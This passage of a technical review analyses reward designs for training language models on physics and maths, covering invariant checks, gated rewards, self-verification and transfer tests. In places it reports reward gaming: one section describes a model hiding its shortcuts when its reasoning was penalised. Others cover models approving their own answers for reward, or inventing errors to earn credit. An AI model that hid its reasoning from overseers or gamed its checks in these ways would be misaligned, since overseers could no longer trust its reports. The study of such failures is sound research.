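In the second, a model analysed an electrical circuit with a resistance R and an inductance L. All the quantities in its calculation were right and all the tests passed, but in the last line it wrote the bandwidth as R/(2L) instead of R/L. The tests checked the number the program computed, not the formula in the answer. A test that changed the inputs would not have caught the mistake either, since a wrong constant factor doesn't affect how the bandwidth scales with R and L. This is why the reward still includes the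 final answers.

The choice of scorer for the description mattered less. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a much smaller model to extract facts from the description, the 8B model's score on PhysReason fell from 47.9% to 45.8%. When the scorer instead graded the whole description from 1 to 5, the same replacement lowered the score from 47.1% to 44.2%. Extracting facts is easier than judging physics, so using a weak model for it does less harm.

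These experiments do not show how much the invariants themselves contributed. The reward combines them with tests of agreement between steps and tests that change the inputs, and no run separates the three. The tests also draw on each problem's reference solution. In the spring-and-ball problem, for example, one "invariant" test requires the spring's energy to be mgR/2, which is the answer to the first part of the question. The reward is therefore closer to marking work against a model solution than to checking an unknown result.

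Access to the solution can't be the whole explanation, though. In another comparison, a language model given the reference solution graded each answer from 1 to 5. The model trained with these grades as its reward scored only 33.2% on PhysReason, about the same as with the outcome reward.

The training data also differed. Every model trained on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but only the new method used solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in the two-part format. To separate the effects, the researchers skipped the training on worked solutions, and the 8B model reached 37.3% with the new reward and 31.4% with the 1-to-5 grade. With the rewritten solutions and the 1-to-5 grade, it reached 32.9%. The new reward therefore helps without the rewritten data, which don't help much on their own. But most of the improvement from 30.0% to 47.9% appears only when the two are combined.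 The researchers don't report a result for the outcome reward with the rewritten data, which would be the most informative comparison.

### Gates in front of a graded score

Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, used a units check as a gate. Their model receives a table of measurements, along with the name and dimensions of each variable, and has to find the equation that produced them. The reward is

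R = parse × dimensions × (weighted sum of structure, equivalence and fit)

"Parse" is 1 if the software can read the equation and 0 otherwise. "Dimensions" is 1 if the equation is dimensionally consistent, which means that added terms have the same dimensions, the argument of a sine or logarithm is a pure number, and the result has the dimensions of the target variable. This is a real units check, unlike the one in Physics-R1. The terms in brackets give partial credit for resembling the true equation and fitting the data.

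A gate can be useful in this setting because a model with enough freedom could fit the measurements well with an equation that adds a length to a time. The fit alone would earn the equation a high score, but the gate sets that score to zero.

Yao and colleagues created the training problems by generating random equations and randomly assigning physical quantities to the variables. They discarded combinations with inconsistent dimensions, so the remaining equations have consistent dimensions, but most don't describe any law of nature.

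After supervised training on such problems, the model found an accurate equation 43.75% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the gated reward raised this to 46.48%. These figures would match 112 and 119 successes on a test of 256 equations. If the test was that size, a gain of seven could easily be chance, unless the model lost almost none of the equations it had found before. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the gate from that of the reward terms behind it. Accuracy rose much further, to 55.08%, with a search at the time of use, in which the model proposed changes and the software measured how well they fitted.

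Another gated design has stronger evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature vary over space and time. The gate requires the program to run without an error and return a table that has the right shape and contains only finite numbers. This gate is weak because a program that returns zero everywhere would pass it.

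The reward multiplies the gate's verdict by two further scores. The first is exp(−error/T), where the error is measured relative to a hidden reference solution and T sets how fast the score falls. If T were 0.1, an error of 1% would score 0.90, an error of 10% would score 0.37, and an error of 50% would score less than 0.01. Cai and colleagues interpret this score as the chance of passing a test whose tolerance is uncertain. A graded score can distinguish between programs that both run but differ in accuracy by orders of magnitude.

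The second score uses the residual, which measures how far the output is from satisfying the equation. Rewarding the smallest possible residual would favour trivial outputs. For example, a constant temperature throughout a metal rod satisfies the heat equation perfectly, even if the rod should be hot at one end. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the output's residual with that of the reference solution, whose residual is never exactly zero because the solution is a numerical approximation. The constant temperature then scores badly on both measures.

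To find out what the graded accuracy score contributed, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the gate alone and with the gate multiplied by that score. The table shows how often each version's programs passed the evaluation on the eight kinds of equation used in training and on ten other kinds.

| Reward | Trained equations, one attempt | Trained equations, eight attempts | Other equations, one attempt | Other equations, eight attempts |
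|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 58% | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Gate × accuracy | 71% | 84% | 10% | 33% |

Accuracy here means agreement with a reference solution, so the improvement came from a graded outcome reward, not from an invariant. The gate alone was a poor guide, as expected, because a table of zeros can pass it.

The effect of the second score, which does test an invariant, is harder to determine. The main results apparently include all three factors. In them, the same model passed 68% of the time with one attempt and 83% with eight on the trained equations, almost the same as without the equation score. On the other equations, it passed 57% of the time with eight attempts, compared with 33% in the table. That would be a substantial benefit if the runs were otherwise alike, but the two sets of results come from separate experiments.

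### Filtering a model's own solutions

*Self-training* is a simpler method that doesn't need reinforcement learning. A model writes many solutions, a program discards those that fail the checks, and the model trains on the rest as if they were worked examples. The developer can repeat the process with the improved model. If the checks are invariants, the developer doesn't need reference answers.

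Arithmetic word problems have several invariants of this kind. Suppose a class of 30 children splits into two groups, one with four more children than the other. The right answer is 13 and 17. A sign check would discard −4 and 34, because a group can't have a negative number of children. A whole-number check would discard 12.5 and 17.5. A sum check would discard 15 and 19, which add up to 34. But 12 and 18 would pass all three checks, so this wrong answer would go into the training data.

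How much filtering improves the training data depends on the share of wrong solutions the checks catch. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, 400 of which are right, and the checks discard 30% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The training data then contain 400 right solutions and 420 wrong ones, so 49% are right, compared with 40% before filtering. If the checks discarded 90% of the wrong solutions, 87% of the remaining data would be right.

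Filtering also handles a useless check worse than reinforcement learning does. If every solution passes, reinforcement learning leaves the model unchanged, but filtering would keep every solution and train the model on all its mistakes. Even with good checks, easy problems would make up a growing share of the filtered data because the model passes them more often.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in their models, problems and ways of scoring, so no single factor can explain all the results. The informativeness of the checks probably matters most. Suppose an answer earns a bonus b for passing a check with detection power d and false alarm rate f. A right answer earns the bonus with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − d. On average, the check therefore widens the gap between right and wrong answers by

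b × (1 − f) − b × (1 − d) = b × (d − f)

If a check passes right and wrong answers equally often, the bonus doesn't widen the gap between them, but it still varies from answer to answer and adds noise to training. The units and fraction terms in Physics-R1 are probably close to this case, since a wrong solution can easily include units and a fraction. If we are interpreting the reported error rates of the law-based tests correctly, d − f for those tests is roughly 0.8, at least for solutions that run.

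Training also changes these rates, so the easiest way for the model to pass matters. A model can earn the fraction bonus just by writing a fraction. To pass a test that compares the change in kinetic energy with the work done, it generally has to get the speed right, because the test uses the forces and distances from the problem. The law-based tests had this advantage because their builders could consult the solution when choosing what to test, which a developer who has only the question can't do.

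The two studies also differed in how much they needed an extra signal. Before training, Physics-R1 drops the roughly 22% of problems that the model always or never solves. It then samples 16 answers to each remaining problem, so most groups should contain both right and wrong answers, and the outcome reward works well without an extra signal. Yang and colleagues used eight answers per group and kept the hard problems, so their outcome reward gave no signal in almost a third of the groups.

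The law-based tests also had a weaker baseline to improve on. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the outcome reward raised the 8B model's score on PhysReason by only 2.8 points. In Physics-R1, it raised the score by 8 to 20 points, depending on the seed. The two studies mark answers differently, and Physics-R1 started from a model that already reasoned at length. But it is generally easier to improve on an outcome reward that produces only a small gain.

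Gates avoid the main fault of bonuses, since an answer gets no reward just for passing a gate, but they make false alarms more harmful. In the earlier group of eight answers, the two right ones each have an advantage of +1.73. If a gate wrongly flags one of them, the other gets +2.65 and the flagged answer gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers, so training discourages a correct solution. With a bonus of 0.15, the same mistake would barely change the flagged answer's score. A gate is therefore best for a check with very few false alarms, such as whether a program runs, while a check that depends on sign conventions is safer as one test among many.

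### Scoring the reasoning or the result

The designs also differ in which part of the model's output they score. The rewards for equations and for solver programs score only the finished equation or program. Physics-R1's units and fraction terms search the text of the solution, and the rubric of Lilienthal and colleagues includes a grade for the reasoning. Scoring the reasoning is appealing because an outcome reward gives full credit to a right answer reached through two errors that cancel.

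But a model under pressure to write acceptable reasoning may change what it writes without changing what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

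A penalty for violating an invariant could go wrong in a similar way, although the Google run concerned shortcuts and not physical laws. A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning contains inconsistent units could learn to stop writing units. The inconsistency would remain, but neither the checker nor a reader could detect it. Requiring at least one unit, as in Physics-R1, doesn't prevent this, because the model can attach a unit to one number where it causes no inconsistency and omit the rest.

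Such a penalty would also discourage the habit it is meant to teach. A student who writes T = √(g/L), notices that the units are wrong and inverts the fraction has used the check well, but a program that scans the reasoning for violations would deduct points for the first formula. A model that never wrote down a doubtful formula would score higher under this reward than one that tested and corrected its formulas.

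Yang and colleagues' method falls between scoring the reasoning and scoring only the result. It scores the model's working, which the model writes out separately in a fixed format for the software to run. A model can't improve its test score just by leaving out a sentence that reveals a mistake, because a missing quantity fails the tests that need it. The written description is easier to manipulate, since a model can list the right laws and then ignore them in the calculation. The circuit problem shows that the final line can also differ from the working, even when the working passes every test.

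A developer can therefore leave the model's exploratory reasoning unscored and ask for a finished solution that states each quantity with its value and unit. The developer then runs the checks on that solution and bases the outcome reward on its last line. This leaves the model free to make mistakes in its reasoning and find them.

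## Training a model to judge its own answers

An invariant reward depends on a condition that someone has specified, such as matching units. Developers can also reward a model for judging its own answers correctly, without telling it what to look for. The model solves a problem and labels its solution right or wrong, and a program uses the reference answer to check that label.

Suppose a model gives the period of a pendulum as π√(L/g), half the right value, and then reviews its answer. The table shows how a *verdict reward* would score three possible reviews.

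| Verdict | Reason | Verdict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | It leaves out the swing back | 1 |
| Incorrect | The units are wrong | 1 |
| Correct | The units are right | 0 |

The review earns the full reward even though the second reason is false, and the third reason earns nothing even though it is true. A verdict reward can therefore teach a model to find errors that no listed check covers, but it doesn't teach any particular check.

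### Rewarding only the verdict

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compared two ways of training Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. One version of each model earned rewards only for solving the problems, and the other only for judging its own solutions. Each step of the second kind of training works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem in a batch, and a program labels each one right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.
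2. The software discards solutions that are malformed, too long or lack a single final answer. It also drops every problem that the model got wrong each time.
3. From the rest, it selects solutions to many different problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model judges these solutions and earns a reward for each correct verdict.

The third step is necessary because a model that solves only 10% of its problems could otherwise judge its answers correctly 90% of the time by calling them all wrong.

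The researchers then tested how well the models judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This measures judging in general, and not only self-verification.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 45.9% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judging and made the middle-sized model's judging worse. But it improved the largest model's judging almost as much as training to judge did, so the finding that training to solve doesn't improve judging may apply only to small models.

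More surprisingly, the models trained only to judge also solved about as many problems as the others, with much shorter solutions. These are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | Solved, trained to solve | Solved, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
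| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

For the largest model, training to solve may be a weak baseline. The model scored 70.9% on MATH-500 after that training, but *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 73.8% before either kind of training. The two studies used different settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that training to solve didn't work well. The smallest model provides a better comparison. *FABSVer* lists it at 37.5% before training, and it scored about 54% after either kind.

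The researchers attribute the shorter solutions to better judgement, since a model that can detect its errors can skip needless rechecking. The training method could also explain them. Rewarding right answers often makes models write more, but training on verdicts, as done here, never rewards a long solution and discards the longest ones.

The three models did best when the researchers alternated between the two kinds of training. They solved 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% of the problems, 0.9 to 2.5 points more than when they were trained only to solve problems.

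### Right verdicts for false reasons

A mathematical proof has no final answer for a program to compare with a reference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts therefore scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. The reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted score and the expert's, provided the verifier's output had the right format.

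This reward has the weakness shown in the pendulum example. If a proof deserves a 0 because it assumes what it sets out to prove, a verifier can invent an arithmetic error, predict 0 and still earn the full reward. Invented errors would also mislead a model repairing the proof.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to judge the first one's criticisms. Experts rated reviews by whether the problems they listed were real and justified the review's score, and the second verifier learned to predict those ratings. The researchers then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second verifier's rating of its review. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. Because the second verifier gave these ratings, the rise could partly reflect reviews that earn higher ratings without being more accurate.

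The next step was to train a prover, a model that writes proofs. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (rating of its self-review)

The first verifier supplies the proof score, and the second rates the self-review. The table assumes that every self-review gets the top rating.

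| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a prover's proof fails, the prover receives a reward of 0.24 for marking it as failed and zero for marking it as correct. The reward is much higher if the prover finds and fixes the flaw before finishing.

"Honest" here means that the prover agrees with the verifier. If both miss an error, the prover earns the full reward for a wrong proof. This is a risk because the prover starts training from the verifier's weights. Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by having the verifier review each new proof many times. If enough reviews report a serious problem and the second verifier confirms it, the proof gets a low score and becomes training data for the verifier. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the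 human experts entirely.

Experts did grade the final results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For these results it started with 64 proofs per problem, reviewed each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. On the problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. The experiments don't include a prover trained without the self-assessment reward, so they can't show how much that reward contributed.

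### Verdicts and answers in one response

Writing a solution and judging it separately makes training slow. Pan and colleagues had the model do both in one response, with a reward that depends on both:

| Answer | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

Training took 51% to 71% as long as it did with an earlier method that kept the steps separate. The 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts were right 73.7% of the time on average, compared with 46.6% after training on answers alone. It also solved slightly more problems (44.1% compared with 41.7%).

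However, the reward favours approval. If a model assigns its answer a probability p of being right, its expected reward is p for saying "correct" and 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p) for saying "incorrect". The first is larger whenever p exceeds one third, so the model maximises its expected reward by approving even answers with p between one third and one half, which are probably wrong.

Early in training, the models called nearly all their answers correct, so their verdicts became more accurate only because their answers improved. Pan and colleagues call this *free-riding*. The models began to recognise their errors later, when their answers had almost stopped improving.

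Unlike *Learning to Self-Verify*, this study tested verdicts on whatever mix of right and wrong answers the model produced. A judge that always gave the more common verdict could therefore score well. The table compares the trained models with such a judge, whose scores follow from the share of problems each model solved. Minerva is a set of quantitative problems that Google researchers compiled.

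| Test | 1.5B model's verdicts | Constant verdict | 7B model's verdicts | Constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 83.1% | 69.4% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 81.9% | 77.6% | 70.1% | 59.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 91.7% | 95.4% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| Minerva | 61.4% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 64.6% |

The 1.5B model scored 91.7% at judging its own answers on AIME, but it would have scored higher by calling every answer wrong. Both models clearly learned to judge on MATH-500 and AMC, while on Minerva they did much worse than they would have by giving every answer the same verdict.

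### Learning from a judge that has seen the solution

A verdict marks a solution as wrong but doesn't locate the error. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a verifier to find the error by imitating a better-informed copy of itself. The copy sees the reference solution, so it only has to compare two solutions. For the pendulum, it would see 2π√(L/g) next to π√(L/g) and could point out the missing factor of 2. The verifier sees only π√(L/g) and learns to produce the same criticism. The verifier also gets a reward based on its verdict.

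The researchers used Qwen3-8B as both solver and verifier in a revision loop of up to 20 rounds. On problems the solver originally got right less than 20% of the time, the loop reached 20.6% accuracy with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. Training with a verdict reward alone helped only marginally. Adding a second judge of the criticisms, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had little effect, but the researchers used GPT-5.2 as that judge because they didn't have the original second verifier.

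On hard science questions, the gain was larger. Accuracy was 11.4% with the untrained verifier and 42.4% with the trained one.

In another experiment, Wu and Raghunathan separated the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict, a control missing from the study of materials data. They replaced every verdict with the true one and varied only the feedback. Compared with telling the solver only that its answer seemed incorrect, the untrained verifier's criticisms raised accuracy on the hard problems by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's raised it by another 3.2. Explanations therefore help a solver even when it has already been told that its answer is wrong.

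Training the solver inside this loop also raised the accuracy of its first attempts, before any feedback, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems. More of the ordinary training brought no gain.

### Filtering with named questions

*Self-verified distillation* doesn't reward verdicts at all. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, use self-training, with the model itself as the filter. It writes eight solutions to each problem and puts each through three checks:

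- *Cycle consistency.* The model guesses the question from the solution, then judges whether its guess matches the original question.
- *Facts and logic.* It looks for false statements and faulty steps.
- *Correctness.* It judges whether the answer is right.

The model repeats each check five times, and a solution enters the training data only if it passes every time. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another competition. The average gain was 8.4 points; the abstract's figure of 16.7 is the sum of the two gains. On programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse.

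When the researchers used only a simple question about correctness, the average gain was 4.9 points. Lee and Liang conclude that the kind of check matters. But a solution had to pass one check five times in the simple version and three checks five times each in the full version, so the full version may have done better partly because it was stricter.

The cycle-consistency check is the easiest to identify, and it can catch a solution to the wrong problem, such as a program that removes only the extra copies of a number when the user wanted every copy removed. Prompts can also name narrower checks. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists several, including whether the answer has the requested unit and a reasonable size, and notes that a program could do part of that check.

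### Judging answers and judging reasoning

A model can judge its final answer alone or read its full reasoning as well. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two methods in versions of Qwen3-4B that had been trained to solve problems in different fields but never to judge. Across nine models, those that solved more problems tended to be better at judging final answers (a correlation of 0.63) and worse at judging full reasoning (−0.53).

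The second correlation depends heavily on one model, which trained on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use together. It scored 73.9% at judging final answers, slightly above the 71.8% of the model all the versions started from, but only 58.1% at judging full reasoning, down from 83.3%. Without this model, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.35, which is weak evidence with only eight models. A version that trained only on tool use scored 91.1% on full reasoning, so better solving doesn't always come with worse judging.

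The drop was largest on instructions such as "answer in exactly three bullet points", where the mixed model's score for judging full reasoning fell to 27.5%. Most of its mistakes must have been rejections of right answers or verdicts that the software couldn't read, because the model followed about 94% of the instructions and would have scored about 94% by approving everything. The researchers suggest that a judge reads the plan to write three bullet points and approves the answer without noticing that it has four, but that can't be the main cause here.

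### Checks or surface signs?

A higher judging score doesn't show whether a model has learned to test a condition or has learned that wrong solutions tend to look different from right ones.

In one case, researchers identified the check a model uses. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small model to combine given numbers into a target, such as 20, 14 and 40 into 28. The model tries combinations one at a time and marks each "not 28" or, as with 40 × 14 / 20, "this works". The researchers found components, called attention heads, that attend to the target in the question. Switching off as few as three of the model's 576 heads stopped it from recognising a correct result. The model therefore appears to compare each result with the target. This check is much simpler than working out whether energy is conserved,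 because the target is written in the question.

A model can also learn shortcuts from verdict training. Suppose it solves an easy problem seven times out of eight and a hard one once out of eight. Half of the 16 solutions are right, as in the balanced data of *Learning to Self-Verify*. A judge that approves every solution to the easy problem and rejects every solution to the hard one would be right 14 times out of 16 without reading any of them. Developers could prevent this by pairing a right and a wrong solution to each problem.

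A judge can also find shortcuts in the solutions themselves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) counts self-contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers as surface-level errors, which a judge can notice without understanding the problem. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two models trained to grade reasoning steps ignored changes in style but caught logical faults inconsistently.

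*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* provides the best evidence that training a model to judge answers teaches it more than shortcuts. GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models were asked to continue them. The model trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. Guessing that a problem is hard wouldn't help a model recover from a planted mistake. But the paper doesn't separate the results by type of mistake, and some of the planted mistakes may have contradicted the text around them.

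A decisive experiment would plant errors that break known invariants. For the two masses on a pulley, where the right acceleration is g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), the set could include these answers:

| Answer | Units | Free fall if m₂ = 0 | Energy conserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right formula, reworded solution | pass | pass | pass |
| Right formula, result stated in m/s | fail | pass | pass |
| g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²) | pass | pass | fail |
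| g(m₁ − m₂)/(2(m₁ + m₂)) | pass | fail | fail |

The second and third answers each break exactly one of the three invariants. No formula can break only the free-fall condition, because conservation of energy fixes the acceleration. But if a model catches the error in the fourth answer more often than the error in the third, it may be using that condition.

The rest of each solution must follow from the planted error, because a contradiction would reveal it. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) removes other clues from logic problems by using random names and corrupting a randomly chosen axiom. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains one model to turn correct steps into subtly wrong ones. That model could supply many planted errors, though a program would still have to confirm which invariants each one breaks. The reworded solutions measure false alarms, and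 *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) already tests fact-checkers with rewordings that leave the physical claim unchanged.

Researchers would give this test to the same model before training, after training it to solve problems, and after training it to judge answers. If the model learns to check units from training to judge, it should catch more of the unit errors across many kinds of problem, without rejecting more of the reworded solutions. If it learns surface signs of error instead, it should improve on errors that leave a contradiction in the text, but little or not at all on errors that the rest of the solution agrees with.

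## Which invariants models learn, and whether the learning transfers

A model trained to notice mismatched units may learn only that check, or it may learn a broader habit that also leads it to notice a chemical equation that gains an atom. To tell which it learned, researchers need to test it on a *held-out invariant*, a type of invariant they left out of training. Two studies come close to such a test, one with laboratory data and one with forecasts. Neither found reliable transfer, though both have weaknesses that limit what they prove.

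### What the checker needs to know

One way to order invariants is by how much information a checker needs. Accounting has examples at every level:

- *The output alone.* A program can test whether a balance sheet balances by adding up the figures on it.
- *The problem as well.* Opening cash has to equal last year's closing cash, so the program also needs last year's accounts.
- *Outside data.* The cash figure has to match the money in the bank, so the program needs the bank's records.

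The same ordering works in chemistry. An equation must have the same number of atoms of each element on both sides. Both CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, for burning methane, and CH₄ + O₂ → C + 2H₂O, in which the carbon turns to soot, meet this requirement. If the question says that the methane burns completely, the second equation is wrong, but a checker can detect the error only by reading the question. Checking how much heat the reaction gives off requires measured energies. Valence rules, which limit how many bonds an atom can form, need only the output, but they can raise false alarms. For example, a rule that carbon always forms four bonds would reject carbon monoxide.

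These examples illustrate the ordering, but the experiments described so far don't measure how often models satisfy accounting identities, atom balance or valence rules. Forecasting research has produced more measurements of this kind. If exactly one of several outcomes will happen, their probabilities must add up to 1, and a program can test this from the forecasts alone. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise forecasts that break such rules.

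| What the checker needs | Examples | Best evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output alone | Syntax, types, matching units, balanced atoms, probabilities that add up to 1 | Training cut violations by more than 80% in Yuan and colleagues' forecasts | The output is consistent but wrong |
| The problem as well | Energy conserved from given starting values, limiting cases, symmetry | Rewards based on physical laws raised test scores for Yang and colleagues | The model changes the problem, or gets a constant factor wrong |
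| Outside data | A crystal's computed stability | 66–80% of nine models' stability claims passed a check by Kurban and colleagues | The model gives the most common answer whatever the material |

The ordering describes the checker's job, and a simple check can still be hard for a model to satisfy. For example, software can enforce types while a model writes a program, but it can't make a model's forecasts add up if the model answers each question in a separate conversation.

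### Nine models and six physical checks

Kurban and colleagues applied their six checkers to nine models. The table shows the percentage of checkable claims that passed. Each figure for a single check is based on 44 to 90 claims.

| Model | Diffraction | Scale bars | Raman | Stability | Band gap | Magnetisation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80 | 95 | 83 | 66 | 66 | 77 | 77 |
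| GPT-5.6-Sol | 82 | 91 | 76 | 74 | 67 | 73 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 95 | 7 | 80 | 67 | 68 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 98 | 19 | 76 | 69 | 76 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 95 | 24 | 72 | 72 | 70 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 52 | 100 | 28 | 73 | 70 | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 58 | 89 | 9 | 77 | 64 | 51 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 67 | 15 | 74 | 54 | 77 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47 | 80 | 13 | 71 | 69 | 53 | 55 |

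Pass rates vary most between models on Raman spectra, from 7% to 83%, with the two GPT-5.6 models far ahead. Newer or more expensive models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 did no better overall than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model, did no better than the mid-range Terra. Switching to the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B made no clear difference.

GPT-4o's overall score overstates its performance because its worst subject, Raman spectra, counts for less. Only 44 of its 90 answers on that subject contained a claim that the software could check. If all six checks counted equally, it would score 63%, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%.

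A high pass rate can also come from a weak check. The scale-bar checker flags only features larger than the whole image, which helps explain why most models pass it at least 89% of the time. The stability check is weak for a different reason, which is that most of the materials are unstable. In a separate sample, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called nearly everything unstable, so it was right about 81 of 82 unstable materials and wrong about all eight stable ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could distinguish the two groups, with an average accuracy of 97% across them. Yet the two models' pass rates in the table are almost the same, 74% and 76%.

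This can happen because the stability check's tolerance makes it more lenient than the database's own label in some cases. In those cases, the checker counts an answer of "unstable" as a violation, so a model that applied the database's label perfectly would pass only about 81% of the time.

The diffraction ranking is fragile too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed more often than the commercial models combined at a tolerance of 0.25° instead of 0.5°, but less often at 1°.

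Most of the failures don't seem to come from ignorance of the physics. Of 78 diffraction errors that a reviewer confirmed, 70.5% came from misreading the plot's gridlines or scale. A model can know Bragg's law and still read 30° where the plot shows 28.4°. The GPT-5.6 models' lead on Raman spectra may therefore come more from better plot reading than from better checking. The scale-bar errors are stronger evidence of missing checks, since 61% of the 93 confirmed cases involved the wrong unit or a faulty unit conversion. A model could have caught many of those by comparing its answer with the size of the image.

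### A detector trained on five checks and tested on a sixth

Kurban and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to predict the checkers' verdicts without reference data. This detector reads a text description of the item and the answer, and scores how likely the answer is to contain a violation. They used 2,152 answers labeled with the checkers' verdicts, a fifth of them for testing.

The researchers measured the detector by its *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the cut-off changes. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen answer that passed. Suppose two violations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three passing answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The first violation outscores all three passing answers and the second outscores two, so the violation scores higher in five of the six pairs and the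 AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

The detector's AUC was 0.850 on new items from the types of check it had seen in training. The researchers then trained six more versions, each without one type of check, and tested each version on the type it had not seen.

| Type left out of training | AUC | Violations flagged at the usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 70.6% |
| Diffraction | 0.50 | 3.0% |
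| Scale bars | 0.53 | 90.5% |
| Raman | 0.56 | 0% |
| Stability | 0.44 | 10.3% |
| Band gap | 0.58 | 15.8% |
| Magnetisation | 0.50 | 63.5% |

All six results are close to chance. Taken alone, the band-gap result is slightly better than chance, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.65, but one such result in six tests is unsurprising, and the interval includes 0.5 after correction for multiple tests. The detector flagged most scale-bar violations only because it flagged so many answers, and 24% of its scale-bar flags were correct.

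In the first version of the study, magnetisation was an exception. When it was the type missing from training, the AUC was 0.867, which looked like strong transfer. The researchers then found a data leak. They had split the data by individual answers, so answers about the same item could appear in both the training and test data, and a detector could do well by recognising the item. After they put all the answers about an item on the same side of the split, the AUC fell to 0.503 and they withdrew the claim. The leak may not fully explain the drop, because the AUC on familiar types fell only from 0.858 to 0.850, and the researchers had also corrected a checker and rebuilt the data in the meantime.

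The contrast between 0.85 and 0.5 probably exaggerates how much the detector's performance fell. Among the four models the researchers first tested, about 81% of Raman claims failed, compared with 10% of scale-bar claims. A detector could learn to flag any Raman claim without examining it. If the detector's data has similar failure rates, scoring each answer only by its type's failure rate would give an AUC of about 0.8. That shortcut is useless on a test with only one type of claim. A fairer comparison would use the detector's AUC within each claim type it was trained on, to see whether it had learned any physics that could transfer.

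The detector's failure could also reflect missing facts as much as a failure to learn to check claims. Detecting a false claim about a band gap requires the material's real band gap or an estimate of it, and a model with half a billion parameters has probably memorised few of these values. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a larger model with no training for the task, did better on scale-bar claims, with an AUC of 0.735, but its AUC on diffraction was only 0.49. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on this detector for new kinds of error, but weak evidence about what a large model would learn from checks that use only information in the question, such as unit checks.

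### Heat that stays in the rod

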